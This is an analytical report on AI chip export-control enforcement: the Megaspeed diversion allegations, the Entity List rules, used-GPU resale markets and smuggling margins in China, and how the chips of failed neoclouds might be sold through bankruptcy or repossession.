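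The only physical evidence reported from China is one GB300 rack, which would hold 72 chips. It reportedly turned up in late November 2026 at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese server maker, said it was a licensed sample that had gone to Malaysia in late 2025, and how it reached China is unconfirmed, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). If the report is right, at least one controlled machine got from Malaysia to China, but it accounts for almost none of the 50,000 and may have arrived too late to be in the import total.

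### What Megaspeed, Nvidia and Jensen Huang have said

Megaspeed denies breaking the law. In a statement on November 15, 2026, it said that its business is legitimate, that no verifiable evidence supports the allegations and that its controls follow US rules (Constantin, 2026, *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025*). It had hired outside lawyers to look into the press reports. It also distanced itself from its former chief executive, Alice Huang, who it said had left on August 30, 2025. Singapore's police had investigated her as one of the people who controlled the company. They found too little evidence of an offense, but said she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down that role.

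Nvidia said in the past that it had found no evidence of diversion, but it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, reports that investigators asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia put the company on its internal "no-sell" list the following month. Nvidia may have dropped Megaspeed on suspicion alone.

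The no-sell list may not have stopped the hardware. Speedmatrix's $804 million order to Aivres for GB300 racks is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision, though Reuters could not confirm that Aivres delivered them. Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through server makers and distributors, so an internal ban works only if those companies know of it and obey it. A used-server broker is even further removed from Nvidia than Aivres was.

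Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November 2026 after admitting an affair with Alice Huang, to whom he is not related, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later. Two House committees interviewed him privately on December 1. He said he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on it or why the sales had stopped, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). The committee's Republican majority wrote that summary, and its chairman accused him of "willful blindness", as CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks* (2026) reports. On December 3 he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. Both parties pressed him on smuggling and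 the sales to Megaspeed, and the chairman, Tim Scott, demanded that Nvidia preserve all its records on the subject, according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, testified to the House committees that Megaspeed's lack of revenue or a clear ownership structure had raised no serious concerns when Nvidia reviewed it as a prospective customer, according to Reuters' *US charges person working on behalf of Megaspeed with diverting Nvidia technology* (2026). Those two facts should have prompted the most questions, because the lack of revenue leaves open who is paying, and the sale may need a license depending on who owns the buyer.

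Teter was also asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the US government about Megaspeed as a favor to Alice Huang. He answered that one "must consider the possibility", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). The Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Jensen Huang broke the law.

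### The collapse

US authorities opened their investigation in 2024, but Megaspeed kept ordering hardware well into 2025. BIS officials checked Megaspeed's shipments in person on June 24, 2025, with Alice Huang present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and held her passport. Reporters who visited Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025 saw no signs of activity.

Megaspeed then began to lose its data center space. A Malaysian data center ended the company's tenancy and reassigned its 68.4 megawatts to others, and more landlords dropped it as a tenant. Data centers lease space by electrical power, since power limits how many machines a tenant can run. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 68.4 megawatts could run about 6,800 such servers, or about 55,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. The space may not have been full, since Megaspeed had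 signed for far more than it could easily have filled. One agreement from May 2025 covered 96 megawatts for seven years at $897 million and required a $300 million bank guarantee.

For export control, losing a site may matter more than losing a customer. Servers are easy to inspect while they stay in their racks, but once a tenancy ends, someone has to disconnect them and truck them away, and the landlord has a new tenant waiting.

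By November 13, 2026, Malaysia was investigating whether hardware that Megaspeed's subsidiary had imported had since gone to other countries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. According to the article's headline, the firm at the center of the controversy, presumably Megaspeed, announced an inventory audit to account for all restricted GPUs. Singapore is also still investigating Megaspeed and six people.

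On November 23, BIS filed a rule adding seven companies to the Entity List: Apex, Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and four more companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion. It did not say in the rule that any diversion has occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

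### The charges against Shuwei Shao

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan added Shao, a Chinese electronics executive, to the Super Micro case in a superseding indictment of December 8, 2026. Associated Press' *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) calls the indictment the administration's most definitive allegation so far that Megaspeed helped smuggle chips.

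Prosecutors allege that Shao paid for servers on Megaspeed's behalf, used companies he controlled to hide whom the orders were for, and coordinated shipments to China. According to the Department of Justice, some of the customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is charged with conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, and faces up to 30 years in prison on the three counts combined (Scribner, 2026, *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*). He is a fugitive, so a court may never test the evidence against him. Megaspeed is not a defendant. Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty two months before this version of the indictment, so the plea should not be taken as an admission of the allegations added in it.

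The indictment may have little to do with the missing 50,000 chips. If Shao's companies placed the orders in their own names, the servers might never have been among Megaspeed's recorded imports. In that case, their chips would be in addition to the missing 50,000, and the gap could still have an innocent explanation.

The indictment also raises the possibility that Epoch AI counted some servers twice. Epoch AI treated Super Micro and Megaspeed as separate cases, but they would overlap if some of Super Micro's servers were for Megaspeed and Epoch AI's Megaspeed figure includes those same servers.

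### Who has the servers

Under the known documents, several companies have different claims to the hardware. Speedmatrix ordered most of it and would normally own the part that Aivres delivered. The landlords have custody of whatever is still in their buildings. Apex has security over the equipment listed in the June 2024 pledge, which does not necessarily cover servers that Speedmatrix ordered a year later.

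Reuters could not establish who ultimately used all of the machines, and Malaysian investigators are still trying to determine whether they have left the country. The Entity List designation is a licensing rule. It does not seize the machines, transfer title to them, freeze bank accounts or oblige Megaspeed to give up what it already has.

### Selling a listed company's servers

The designation affects who can take the servers next. BIS explains in the Federal Register that extra license requirements apply to exports, reexports and in-country transfers when a listed entity is a party to the transaction, and that most license exceptions are unavailable. For Megaspeed and the six others, the requirement covers every item subject to the EAR, including cables and cooling pumps, and BIS will review license applications with a presumption of denial.

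Under the regulations, a "party" is the purchaser, the intermediate consignee (somebody who handles the goods on the way), the ultimate consignee or the end user, but not the seller. The designation therefore restricts what Megaspeed can receive much more than what others can buy from it.

| What happens to the servers | Does the listing itself require a license? |
|---|---|
| A landlord, lender or liquidator sells them to an unlisted buyer for its own use | No |
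| Apex takes them in settlement of a debt and becomes their user | Yes |
| An unlisted buyer takes them in order to pass them back to Megaspeed | Yes |
| Megaspeed ships them to a listed affiliate in another country | Yes |
| An investor buys the shares of Speedmatrix | Not for the shares, but Speedmatrix stays on the list |

A "no" in the table does not make a sale free of controls, because the ordinary chip rules still apply to it.

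A secured lender can normally take the hardware and wait if no buyer offers enough. Apex is on the Entity List, so it would need a license to do that and should expect a refusal. It could still have the equipment sold to somebody else and keep the money, because the Entity List controls goods and not payments. The listing therefore pushes Apex toward a sale.

A liquidator would face similar pressure. Spare parts and technical support for machines Speedmatrix still owns now need licenses too, so the servers will lose value if they sit and break down. Selling the hardware is more attractive than selling the company, since a buyer of the company would inherit its place on the list until the government agreed to remove it. Cautious buyers may stay away in either case, fearing that some of the machines have an unlawful history. This would probably lower the price, which may attract buyers who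 ask fewer questions.

Screening the buyer's name against the list is an obvious but limited safeguard. Megaspeed had seven subsidiaries in 2024, and at most five of them can be among the newly listed companies. In September 2025, BIS issued a broader rule that extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended it until November 9, 2026. Unless BIS prolonged that suspension, sellers now have to check a buyer's ownership as well as its name.

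Even then, a front company with no visible link to a listed one would pass. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries, which can be listed only after the fact. Shao's alleged method was similar. Prosecutors say the orders were for Megaspeed but came in under other companies' names, so a seller who checked those names would not have found the connection.

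## The second-hand trade in AI chips inside and outside China

In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions, an established reseller in Minnesota, listed a used AI supercomputer on eBay. The company asked $59.7 million for 300 racks of decommissioned equipment containing 9,600 A100s, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The lot has 24 times as many A100s as the shipment in the Janford Realtor smuggling case, though no public record links Core 4 or this cluster to smuggling. The listing matters here because it gives a public asking price for a large quantity of used, controlled chips.

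That price is about $6,200 per A100, including everything else in the racks. According to ServerNews' *На eBay выставили б/у суперкомпьютер за $60 миллионов* (2026), a Russian trade report, each rack holds four computing servers, with eight A100s apiece, and three management servers. ServerNews values the A100s alone at about $24 million, or $2,500 each, and the main components together at about $28 million, less than half the asking price. Racks, cooling, power supplies and network adapters account for some of the difference, and the rest may be room to negotiate. ServerNews doesn't name a previous owner. At Epoch AI's conversion rate, the cluster is equivalent to about 3,000 H100s, or roughly half a percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all AI chips smuggled into China through 2025.

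### Who sells used AI hardware, and in what lots

Companies that replace their servers usually hand the old ones to an IT disposal firm, which removes them, wipes their data and resells or scraps them. A refurbisher tests and repairs used machines before selling them. One company often does both jobs and also works as a broker. Core 4 Solutions, for example, buys old equipment, destroys the data on it, refurbishes it and sells it with a one-year warranty. In *Meet Core 4*, the company advertises customers in 194 countries.

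Specialist marketplaces have also started to appear. In July 2026, Compute Exchange, which had previously arranged rentals of computing capacity, opened a service for used H100s and A100s. Buyers submit a request, and the company matches them with suppliers and helps with logistics and the transaction. SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026) reports, from the company's own account, that requests have ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands, which means a single buyer could take the whole eBay cluster.

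Most buyers want less than a whole cluster, so sellers break clusters up. On its website, Core 4 Solutions lists three liquid-cooled racks of servers with a fourth rack for cooling and networking (*240x NVIDIA A100 80GB Liquid OCP Cluster*). It also sells single racks of V100s, the model before the A100, and has more than ten in stock (*AI Computing 80x Nvidia V100 32GB SXM2 GPUs + 200GB Switch*).

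| Lot | Chips | Asking price | Price per chip, all equipment included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 racks | 9,600 A100s (40 GB of memory) | $59.7 million | about $6,200 |
| Four racks | 240 A100s (80 GB) | $2.6 million | about $10,800 |
| One rack | 80 V100s (32 GB) | $105,000 | about $1,300 |

The V100 falls outside entry 3A090. Its peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second at 16 bits gives it a TPP of 2,000, and its chip is large enough to keep its performance density below the entry's thresholds. A disposal firm can therefore have controlled and uncontrolled AI servers in the same warehouse, and the salesperson has to know which are which.

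A server that reaches a refurbisher still has serial numbers on its case and main components. The listing for the 240 A100s gives the server model, the processors, the cables and Nvidia's part number for the chips, but no serial numbers, previous owner, country of first sale or export classification. These omissions are unsurprising because buyers mainly want to know whether the machine will work. Disposal firms take most care over the certificate of data destruction, which protects the company that got rid of the server. They send the certificate to that company, and it gives the next owner no information about where the server may lawfully go.

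Splitting a lot makes the records harder to follow. If one invoice covered a thousand servers and a refurbisher sells them to forty buyers, somebody has to prepare an extract of the invoice for each buyer. A refurbisher can also take the A100s out and sell them separately. The server's serial number then stays with the case, and the chips can be traced only if someone recorded their individual serial numbers.

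### Promises from buyers

Sellers of business hardware set conditions on resale and export, usually in their standard terms. *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2026), from the American IT reseller Sterling, requires the buyer to state that it is the end user and to agree not to resell or lease the products. Dell's *Import/Export Compliance* is less strict. It says the products are for the customer's own use and prohibits sales and reexports that break trade laws. *Export Terms*, from the electronic components distributor IBS Electronics, requires customers to certify that they won't use the goods for certain prohibited purposes and makes them responsible for any permission needed to reexport.

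These terms are promises, and a seller learns little from them unless it checks them. Prosecutors say that Company-1 in the Super Micro case also declared itself the end user. Terms of sale bind only the parties that agreed to them, so a lender that later seizes a server has made no promise to Sterling or Dell. The terms still have some value after a violation, because a buyer who signed them will find it harder to claim ignorance.

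Marketplaces publish even less about buyers. *DeepSeek QWEN 14B 30B 70B 671B LLM AI Server*, a listing on eBay's Malaysian site for a used server with eight V100s, carries the standard notice "Seller assumes all responsibility for this listing." Compute Exchange describes its suppliers as qualified, but SiliconANGLE's account of the launch mentions no similar test for buyers. Core 4's company profile covers data destruction and warranties but not customer screening. Marketing pages seldom discuss compliance, so these companies may screen buyers without saying so. Core 4 says it supplies every branch of the US military, so it probably knows something about export rules. An outsider can't tell how closely any of these companies would examine a new customer asking for 240 A100s.

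eBay may not handle the final sale anyway. In *Core 4 Hardware Deals* (2024), a Core 4 salesperson told readers of a web-hosting forum that much of the company's stock was on eBay and invited them to message for a quote. On its page for the 240 A100s, Core 4 also asks bulk buyers to get in touch. This is normal for large purchases, but any check eBay makes on its users would cover only the deals that close on eBay.

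### Why the trade is open in China

US law bans sending these chips to China, and the EAR also apply to resales inside China, but US agents can't raid shops there. Chinese law does not forbid people to buy, sell or repair the chips. In China, "it's just a market," according to GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by an American hardware-review outlet that interviewed middlemen, users and repairers across Asia. Public tenders show Chinese government bodies and the military buying banned models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report.

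China also has its own controls on bringing chips into the country. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, mentions both a customs freeze and the crackdown on smuggling as background to rising prices. The repairers and traders who spoke to Reuters asked not to be named, and they worried about both Chinese and American authorities.

Buyers can easily find a seller by asking the right person in Shenzhen, according to *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026). Some of the chips leave China. One Shenzhen vendor told the *South China Morning Post* about selling to Russians and Iranians too, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026).

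Large deals leave more records. Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers, sold 308 Super Micro and Dell servers to its own Shenzhen subsidiary in May and June 2025 for $92 million. The tax invoices list models that were then available only with restricted chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs*. Sharetronic says it got all its equipment through legal channels, and Dell says it has no record of the sales. The invoices became known because Sharetronic had submitted them to a credit agency while applying for loans, some secured by AI servers. Chinese lenders may therefore have claims on restricted chips as well, and if a borrower there defaults, the chips can go to a new Chinese owner without crossing a border.

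### Idle data centers and repair shops

Some of the used hardware on sale in China comes from developers who built too many data centers. They announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024. Many were in remote provinces with cheap land and electricity, locations that suit training but not services that must respond to users quickly. By early 2025, the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s had dropped from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 yuan (about $10,300), according to TechSpot's summary of an investigation by *MIT Technology Review*. Project leaders were trying to sell their surplus chips, but there were few buyers, according to Xiao Li, a building contractor who had moved into AI infrastructure.

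Data centers also dismantled and resold the RTX 4090D, a gaming card that Nvidia made for China to stay within US limits. Versions with extra memory sold for 20,000 to 40,000 yuan ($2,735 to $5,470). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese data centers refurbing and selling Nvidia RTX 4090D GPUs* reports that a data center must use at least 70% of its capacity to make a profit, but use was below 20%, and some owners sold cards to repay the bank loans used to buy them. Failing neoclouds elsewhere face much the same pressure. The 4090Ds had reached China legally, as had some A100s, which Nvidia sold there for more than two years before the ban. A used Nvidia card on sale in Shenzhen is therefore not by itself evidence of smuggling.

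People in the Chinese industry told Reuters that an Nvidia AI chip running day and night generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair. Nvidia can't legally service restricted chips in China, and about a dozen small companies had taken up the work by July 2025. One had fixed gaming cards for 15 years before it turned to AI chips in late 2024. It now repairs up to 500 AI chips a month, has a test room for 256 servers, and charges 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per chip. Another switched from renting out chips to repairing them. It can handle 200 a month and charges about a tenth of a chip's original price.

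Reuters takes the growth of these shops as a sign that smuggling has been substantial. This is reasonable, since the shops say they mostly fix H100s, which Nvidia never sold in China. But the repair figures are little help in estimating how many chips there are. If each of a dozen shops matched the largest, together they would fix 72,000 chips a year, but nobody has published how many they do fix. Repairers also salvage parts from dead circuit boards, according to GamersNexus, so broken AI hardware that an American liquidator would treat as scrap may still be worth something in Shenzhen.

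### When the price gap pays

Smugglers have to earn enough on the chips that arrive to cover the ones that don't. One server from the eBay cluster, for example, costs about $49,750 at the full asking price, including its share of the racks and networking. The cluster has 1,200 servers with eight A100s each. James reports that A100 servers in China were fetching up to $82,000 in June 2026, three times their earlier price. That figure is presumably for the usual eight-chip server. The earlier price would then be about $3,400 a chip, in line with the $2,800 to $4,500 that used A100s cost in April according to *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article by the hardware dealer Standard Mobile Company.

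The markup is $82,000 divided by $49,750, or 1.65. Nobody publishes the cost of moving a server to China through intermediaries, so suppose that freight, handling and commissions add 10%, or about $5,000. A server that arrives then earns about $27,000. The share of shipments that a smuggler can afford to lose to seizure or theft is

break-even loss rate = 1 − (purchase price + transport) ÷ sale price

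A smuggler of servers like this one makes money on average if fewer than 33% of them go missing (1 − 54,750 ÷ 82,000).

The smuggler's profit depends on what he buys and when. At Core 4's price for the newer 80 GB version, eight A100s and their equipment cost about $86,700, more than the highest reported price in China, so the smuggler would lose money even if every server arrived. Smuggling the cheaper cluster would also have lost money before Chinese prices tripled, when a server of used A100s cost roughly $27,000 in China, about as much as in the United States.

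Reported markups on newer chips have mostly been between 1.3 and 2. Epoch AI lists one broker who sold 4,800 chips worth $180 million at manufacturers' prices for $230 million, a markup of about 1.3, and another who sold about 2,000 chips worth $50 million for $103 million, a markup of about 2. Sharetronic's invoices imply a price of about $299,000 per server, around 1.2 times what Megaspeed's records show it paying for H100 servers. That price is less informative, because Sharetronic was selling to its own subsidiary. With transport again at 10% of the purchase price, the break-even rates are:

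| Markup in China | Share of shipments a smuggler can lose and still break even |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 27% |
| 1.65 (the eBay A100 server) | 33% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 78% |

If smugglers lost goods at Epoch AI's median detection rate of about a quarter, a markup of 1.3 would not cover the losses and 1.5 barely would. But detection often comes only after the chips have reached China, so the actual loss rate is probably well below that, which would explain why brokers accepted markups of 1.3. The formula also leaves out the risk of prison, and a dealer who takes that risk seriously will want a bigger margin than the table shows.

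The last row describes the market for Nvidia's newest servers in late 2026. A B300 server cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $560,000) in China at the end of 2025, and the price more than doubled over the next six months, according to TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the *Financial Times*' interviews with dealers. By late November, sellers were asking up to $3.4 million, which Ferreira puts at five to six times the US price. Prices have kept rising despite a small legal supply. In September, Fadilpasic's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sent its first AI chips to China in months, under tightly controlled terms.

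At a markup of five, a B300 server that reaches China earns about $2.7 million, a hundred times as much as the A100 server in the example. The two take up similar space in a truck and need similar false paperwork, so a smuggler who can get new B300s would have little reason to move used A100s. Used chips become attractive to smugglers who can't get new ones. There may now be more of these smugglers, since the Super Micro arrests and Nvidia's break with Megaspeed have made new hardware harder to obtain. Stricter enforcement makes losses more likely, but it also raises the price of the chips that still get through.

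### Whether a glut would feed the trade

There was no general glut of AI chips in late 2026. People who worry about liquidations often assume that an AI bust would create one and that many of the cheap chips would end up in China. Standard Mobile Company wrote in April that chips were reaching the used market in record volumes, but it sells such hardware and has an interest in saying so. Prices since then suggest a shortage. Renting an H100 cost $3.28 an hour in early September, 22% more than a month before, because companies that couldn't get newer chips used it instead, according to *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (MPAK, 2026) reports that the newer B200 was selling for more than at its launch a year earlier.

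A glut of used chips is still possible. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by the technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, argues that the used market is too small to absorb the chips that large companies will discard. The note responds to Nvidia's claim that old chips move from training to less demanding work and keep their value. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data center hardware a year, and Kshirsagar doubts that enough buyers will want all of it second-hand. Each new generation also does more work per watt, so a data center with a fixed power supply earns more by replacing old chips than by running them. Buyers of used H100s also need power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, so most potential buyers already run data centers and may have surplus chips themselves.

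The note's evidence on prices is out of date. It cites H100 rents of $2.10 an hour in December 2025 as a sign that old chips were earning little more than their running costs. The September figure is more than 50% higher, though it comes from a different price index. CoreWeave has signed contracts to rent out A100s into 2029, nine years after the model's release. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* attributes their continued use partly to the shortage of electricity. Kshirsagar expected that shortage to push old chips out. A shortage of new chips can hide the problems he describes without removing them, so his argument may still prove right when supply catches up.

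A glut's effect on smuggling would depend on where prices fall. The next table uses the same A100 server and keeps the transport cost at $5,000, because a lower price doesn't make the server lighter or easier to disguise.

| Change in price | Purchase price | Sale price in China | Profit if it arrives | Break-even loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $49,750 | $82,000 | $27,250 | 33% |
| Halves outside China only | $24,875 | $82,000 | $52,125 | 64% |
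| Halves in both places | $24,875 | $41,000 | $11,125 | 27% |
| Falls by 80% in both places | $9,950 | $16,400 | $1,450 | 9% |

If AI demand collapsed everywhere, the margin would shrink along with the price, and smuggling old servers would soon stop being worth the trouble. China's surplus in early 2025 shows that prices there can fall a long way. If one neocloud failed while demand stayed strong, other American companies would probably buy its chips before the price dropped much. The dangerous case, shown in the second row, is that old chips lose their value outside China but keep it inside. This could happen if buyers elsewhere moved on to newer models that Chinese companies still couldn't get. Kshirsagar's note is about accounting and doesn't discuss smuggling, but the process it describes would lead to this case.

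The practical drawbacks of old chips also matter less in China than elsewhere. By Nvidia's ratings, an A100 uses about 1.8 times as much electricity as an H100 for the same computing power. A server with eight A100s draws up to 6.5 kilowatts, which costs about $4,600 a year at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is not much for a buyer who has paid $82,000 for the server and had no better option. Suitable sites were also plentiful, at least in 2025, when many Chinese data centers stood mostly empty. The lack of support from Nvidia matters less for old chips than for new ones, because Nvidia's warranty normally lasts three years and most A100s in any country are older than that. A Chinese buyer gives up a refurbisher's warranty like Core 4's and has to pay a Shenzhen shop for repairs instead. One repair costs 14% to 27% of the price of a chip, taken as an eighth of the $82,000 server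 price.

The weeks after the November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies gave an early indication of how far prices inside and outside China can diverge. Thousands of B300s reportedly went up for sale, according to Stan. In the United States, the rent for a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November. In China, it rose by almost 10% from the middle of November, according to *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元* (方, 2026), which cites the *South China Morning Post*. Resellers in Shenzhen said they had run out of B300s and were directing customers to H200s, H100s and A100s, the models a liquidator outside China is most likely to have.

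## Insolvent AI cloud companies and the lenders who take their chips

Liquidators have had few chances to sell AI cloud companies' used chips because few of these companies have failed so far. The clearest example of a failure is Genesis Cloud, a small company in Munich that rented out GPUs. Its homepage listed it as "Genesis Cloud GmbH i.L.", where "i.L." means "in liquidation". Bizety's *The Fall of Neocloud Provider Genesis Cloud* found only one other public sign of the company's end, a post on Reddit.

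### Genesis Cloud and the other failures

Genesis Cloud started in 2018, raised $6.6 million and had 24 employees. It rented out gaming cards for years before it added H100s in November 2023. In the year to March 2023, it had cut the hourly prices of its gaming cards, from $1.30 to $0.70 for an RTX 3090 and from $0.90 to $0.30 for an RTX 3080. Bizety suspects that heavy spending on hardware contributed to the company's failure, but calls the reasons speculative.

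Bizety does not report how many H100s Genesis Cloud had, whether it owned or leased them, or who has them now. At $25,000 each, the low end of the range Bizety gives, the company's entire $6.6 million would have bought 264 of them, enough for 33 servers. It could have bought more with borrowed money.

The letters "i.L." do not prove that Genesis Cloud was insolvent. In Germany, the owners of a solvent company can dissolve it and have a liquidator wind it up. Insolvency is a separate procedure that may follow. In a case decided by Munich's higher regional court (OLG München, 2026), the members of a cooperative voted to dissolve it in April 2024. Its liquidator applied for insolvency proceedings a year and a half later, and they opened in January 2026.

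No major company that mainly runs AI data centers had filed for chapter 11 in the United States by May 2026, according to Compute Law Blog's *Distressed AI data centers and bankruptcy*. The closest case it cites is Gresham Worldwide, a defense business affiliated with a data center operator.

Bitcoin miners are a closer comparison. Their machines can't run AI models, but they fill similar buildings, need similar amounts of power and often serve as security for debt. Two miners filed for bankruptcy in US courts in 2026. NFN8 Group filed in Texas in February, after a fire and a fall in mining income, and Poolin Technology, the Singapore parent of what was once one of the largest mining pools, filed in New Jersey in July.

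### Which neoclouds can still borrow

More failures may follow, because credit has become scarce for the weaker neoclouds. On October 25, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers. He predicted "guppy-level death and consolidation" among more than 200 neoclouds. Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*, attributes the shutoff to lenders' fear that an AI downturn would reduce a neocloud's revenue, customer base and chip values all at once, leaving no second source of repayment. Life insurers, which do much of the private lending to data centers, also have to hold about nine times as much capital against a single-B bond as against an A-minus bond.

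Musk probably overstates the shutoff. By Feeley's own figures, high-yield bonds, the kind that riskier companies sell, made up about 46% of the roughly $80 billion of data center bonds issued in 2026, up from 24% the year before. Riskier borrowers therefore raised about $37 billion, although they may have raised most of it before the autumn. Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026) reports that Nebius, one of the larger neoclouds, took a 364-day loan from Citi while the high-yield market waited for the midterm elections. If the elections caused the delay, some of the shortage of credit was temporary.

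The borrowers in difficulty are small companies without a creditworthy customer. Wing VC reports that they pay 8 to 9 percentage points over the benchmark rate, compared with 2.5 points for Nebius's $775 million loan in July. They also have to put down 25% to 30% of a contract's value in cash, or about $30 million for a modest cluster of 1,024 GPUs. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and data centers, says a new neocloud can't rent data center space until it has a solid customer and lenders lined up. A neocloud that loses one large customer can therefore lose both its credit and its data center space.

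Wing VC's total of more than $20 billion for announced chip-backed loans is too low, because four CoreWeave loans that it describes add up to more than that. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, describes another $12.5 billion for a company set up to buy chips and lease them to xAI, Musk's AI business.

| Borrower | Announced chip-backed borrowing |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave (four of its loans, 2023 to 2026) | $20.9 billion |
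| The company leasing chips to xAI | $12.5 billion |
| Fluidstack | up to $10 billion |
| Lambda | $1.4 billion |
| Nebius | $775 million |
| Crusoe | $425 million |
| Total | about $46 billion |

These are borrowing limits, so borrowers may never have drawn some of the money, and they have presumably repaid part of the rest. If lenders advance about 70% of the hardware's cost, as Wing VC reports for CoreWeave's first loan, $46 billion would correspond to about $66 billion of equipment. At the $30,000 to $44,000 per chip that Megaspeed's orders imply, that would be 1.5 to 2.2 million chips, several times the number that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved into China in 2024 and 2025.

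Feeley expects the failures to come from loans falling due rather than from a lack of demand. He imagines a $1 billion cluster with $700 million of debt. If its resale value fell by 57%, as H100 rents did, the chips would be worth $430 million two years later, and no new lender would refinance the loan. But H100 rents stopped falling in October 2025 and have since recovered strongly, which Feeley says would change his view. A neocloud that missed a repayment in late 2026 would be surrendering chips that other companies wanted.

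### A sale in a US court

A failed neocloud's chips may belong to a subsidiary that borrowed against them. In CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025), the borrower is CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. IV, and a U.S. Bank trust company is the collateral agent, holding the claim on the chips for all the lenders. This arrangement should keep the chips out of the parent's bankruptcy, but Quinn Emanuel's *Emerging Litigation Risks in Financing AI Data Centers Boom* (2026) warns that it may fail if a court decides that the parent never truly sold the chips to the subsidiary. The chips could then go back to the parent's estate. No court has yet ruled on this for an AI data center, so in a first large failure the parties might have to argue about who may sell the chips before anyone sells them.

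Poolin's case shows how a section 363 sale works. The company stopped mining in Texas on July 10, 2026, and filed for bankruptcy on July 22. It already had a first bidder, Thor CALAP, whose $52 million offer set the minimum price, according to The Block's *Former bitcoin miner Poolin files Chapter 11* (2026). Such a bidder, known as a stalking horse, values the business early and usually gets some compensation if another bidder wins. The court then set a September 8 deadline for bids, a September 10 auction and a September 18 hearing to approve the result.

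Two affiliates of Hut 8, a larger mining and data center company, won the two Texas sites, and the sale order named a backup buyer for each site in case the affiliates failed to pay, according to Bondoro's *Poolin Technology PTE. Ltd*. The hearing came 58 days after the filing. Compute Law Blog gives 30 to 90 days as the usual range for a fast sale.

A neocloud's sale of its chips would follow the same steps, and the lender's claim would move from the chips to the money paid for them. Bidders normally have to say who they are and show that they can pay, so the seller can ask at that point who will use the chips and where. The judge, however, mainly checks that the process was fair and the price adequate.

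NFN8's bankruptcy shows how confused ownership can be. The company had sold several thousand mining machines to investors and leased them back, in deals with more than 250 counterparties, according to ElevenFlo, which covers US bankruptcies. Someone has to work out who owns each machine before selling any of them. A neocloud with similar leases would have the same problem, and if its inventory doesn't show who owns a server, it is unlikely to show the server's export history.

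### Repossession without a bankruptcy

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the US states have adopted, governs how lenders repossess chips. The lender first declares a default and demands repayment of the whole debt. It may then take the servers if nobody resists, get a court order if somebody does, or disable the servers and sell them on the borrower's premises. The sale can be a public auction or a private deal. The lender has to notify the borrower and certain other creditors beforehand, and ten days' notice is normally enough.

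Every part of the sale has to be "commercially reasonable", and any money left over after the lenders are paid goes back to the borrower. The borrower therefore has an interest in the price and can sue if it was too low. A lender who turned down the highest bidder because of a vague suspicion about China would want to record its reasons. The rule gives a lender more reason to worry about a low price than about an evasive buyer, although it does not require an unlawful sale.

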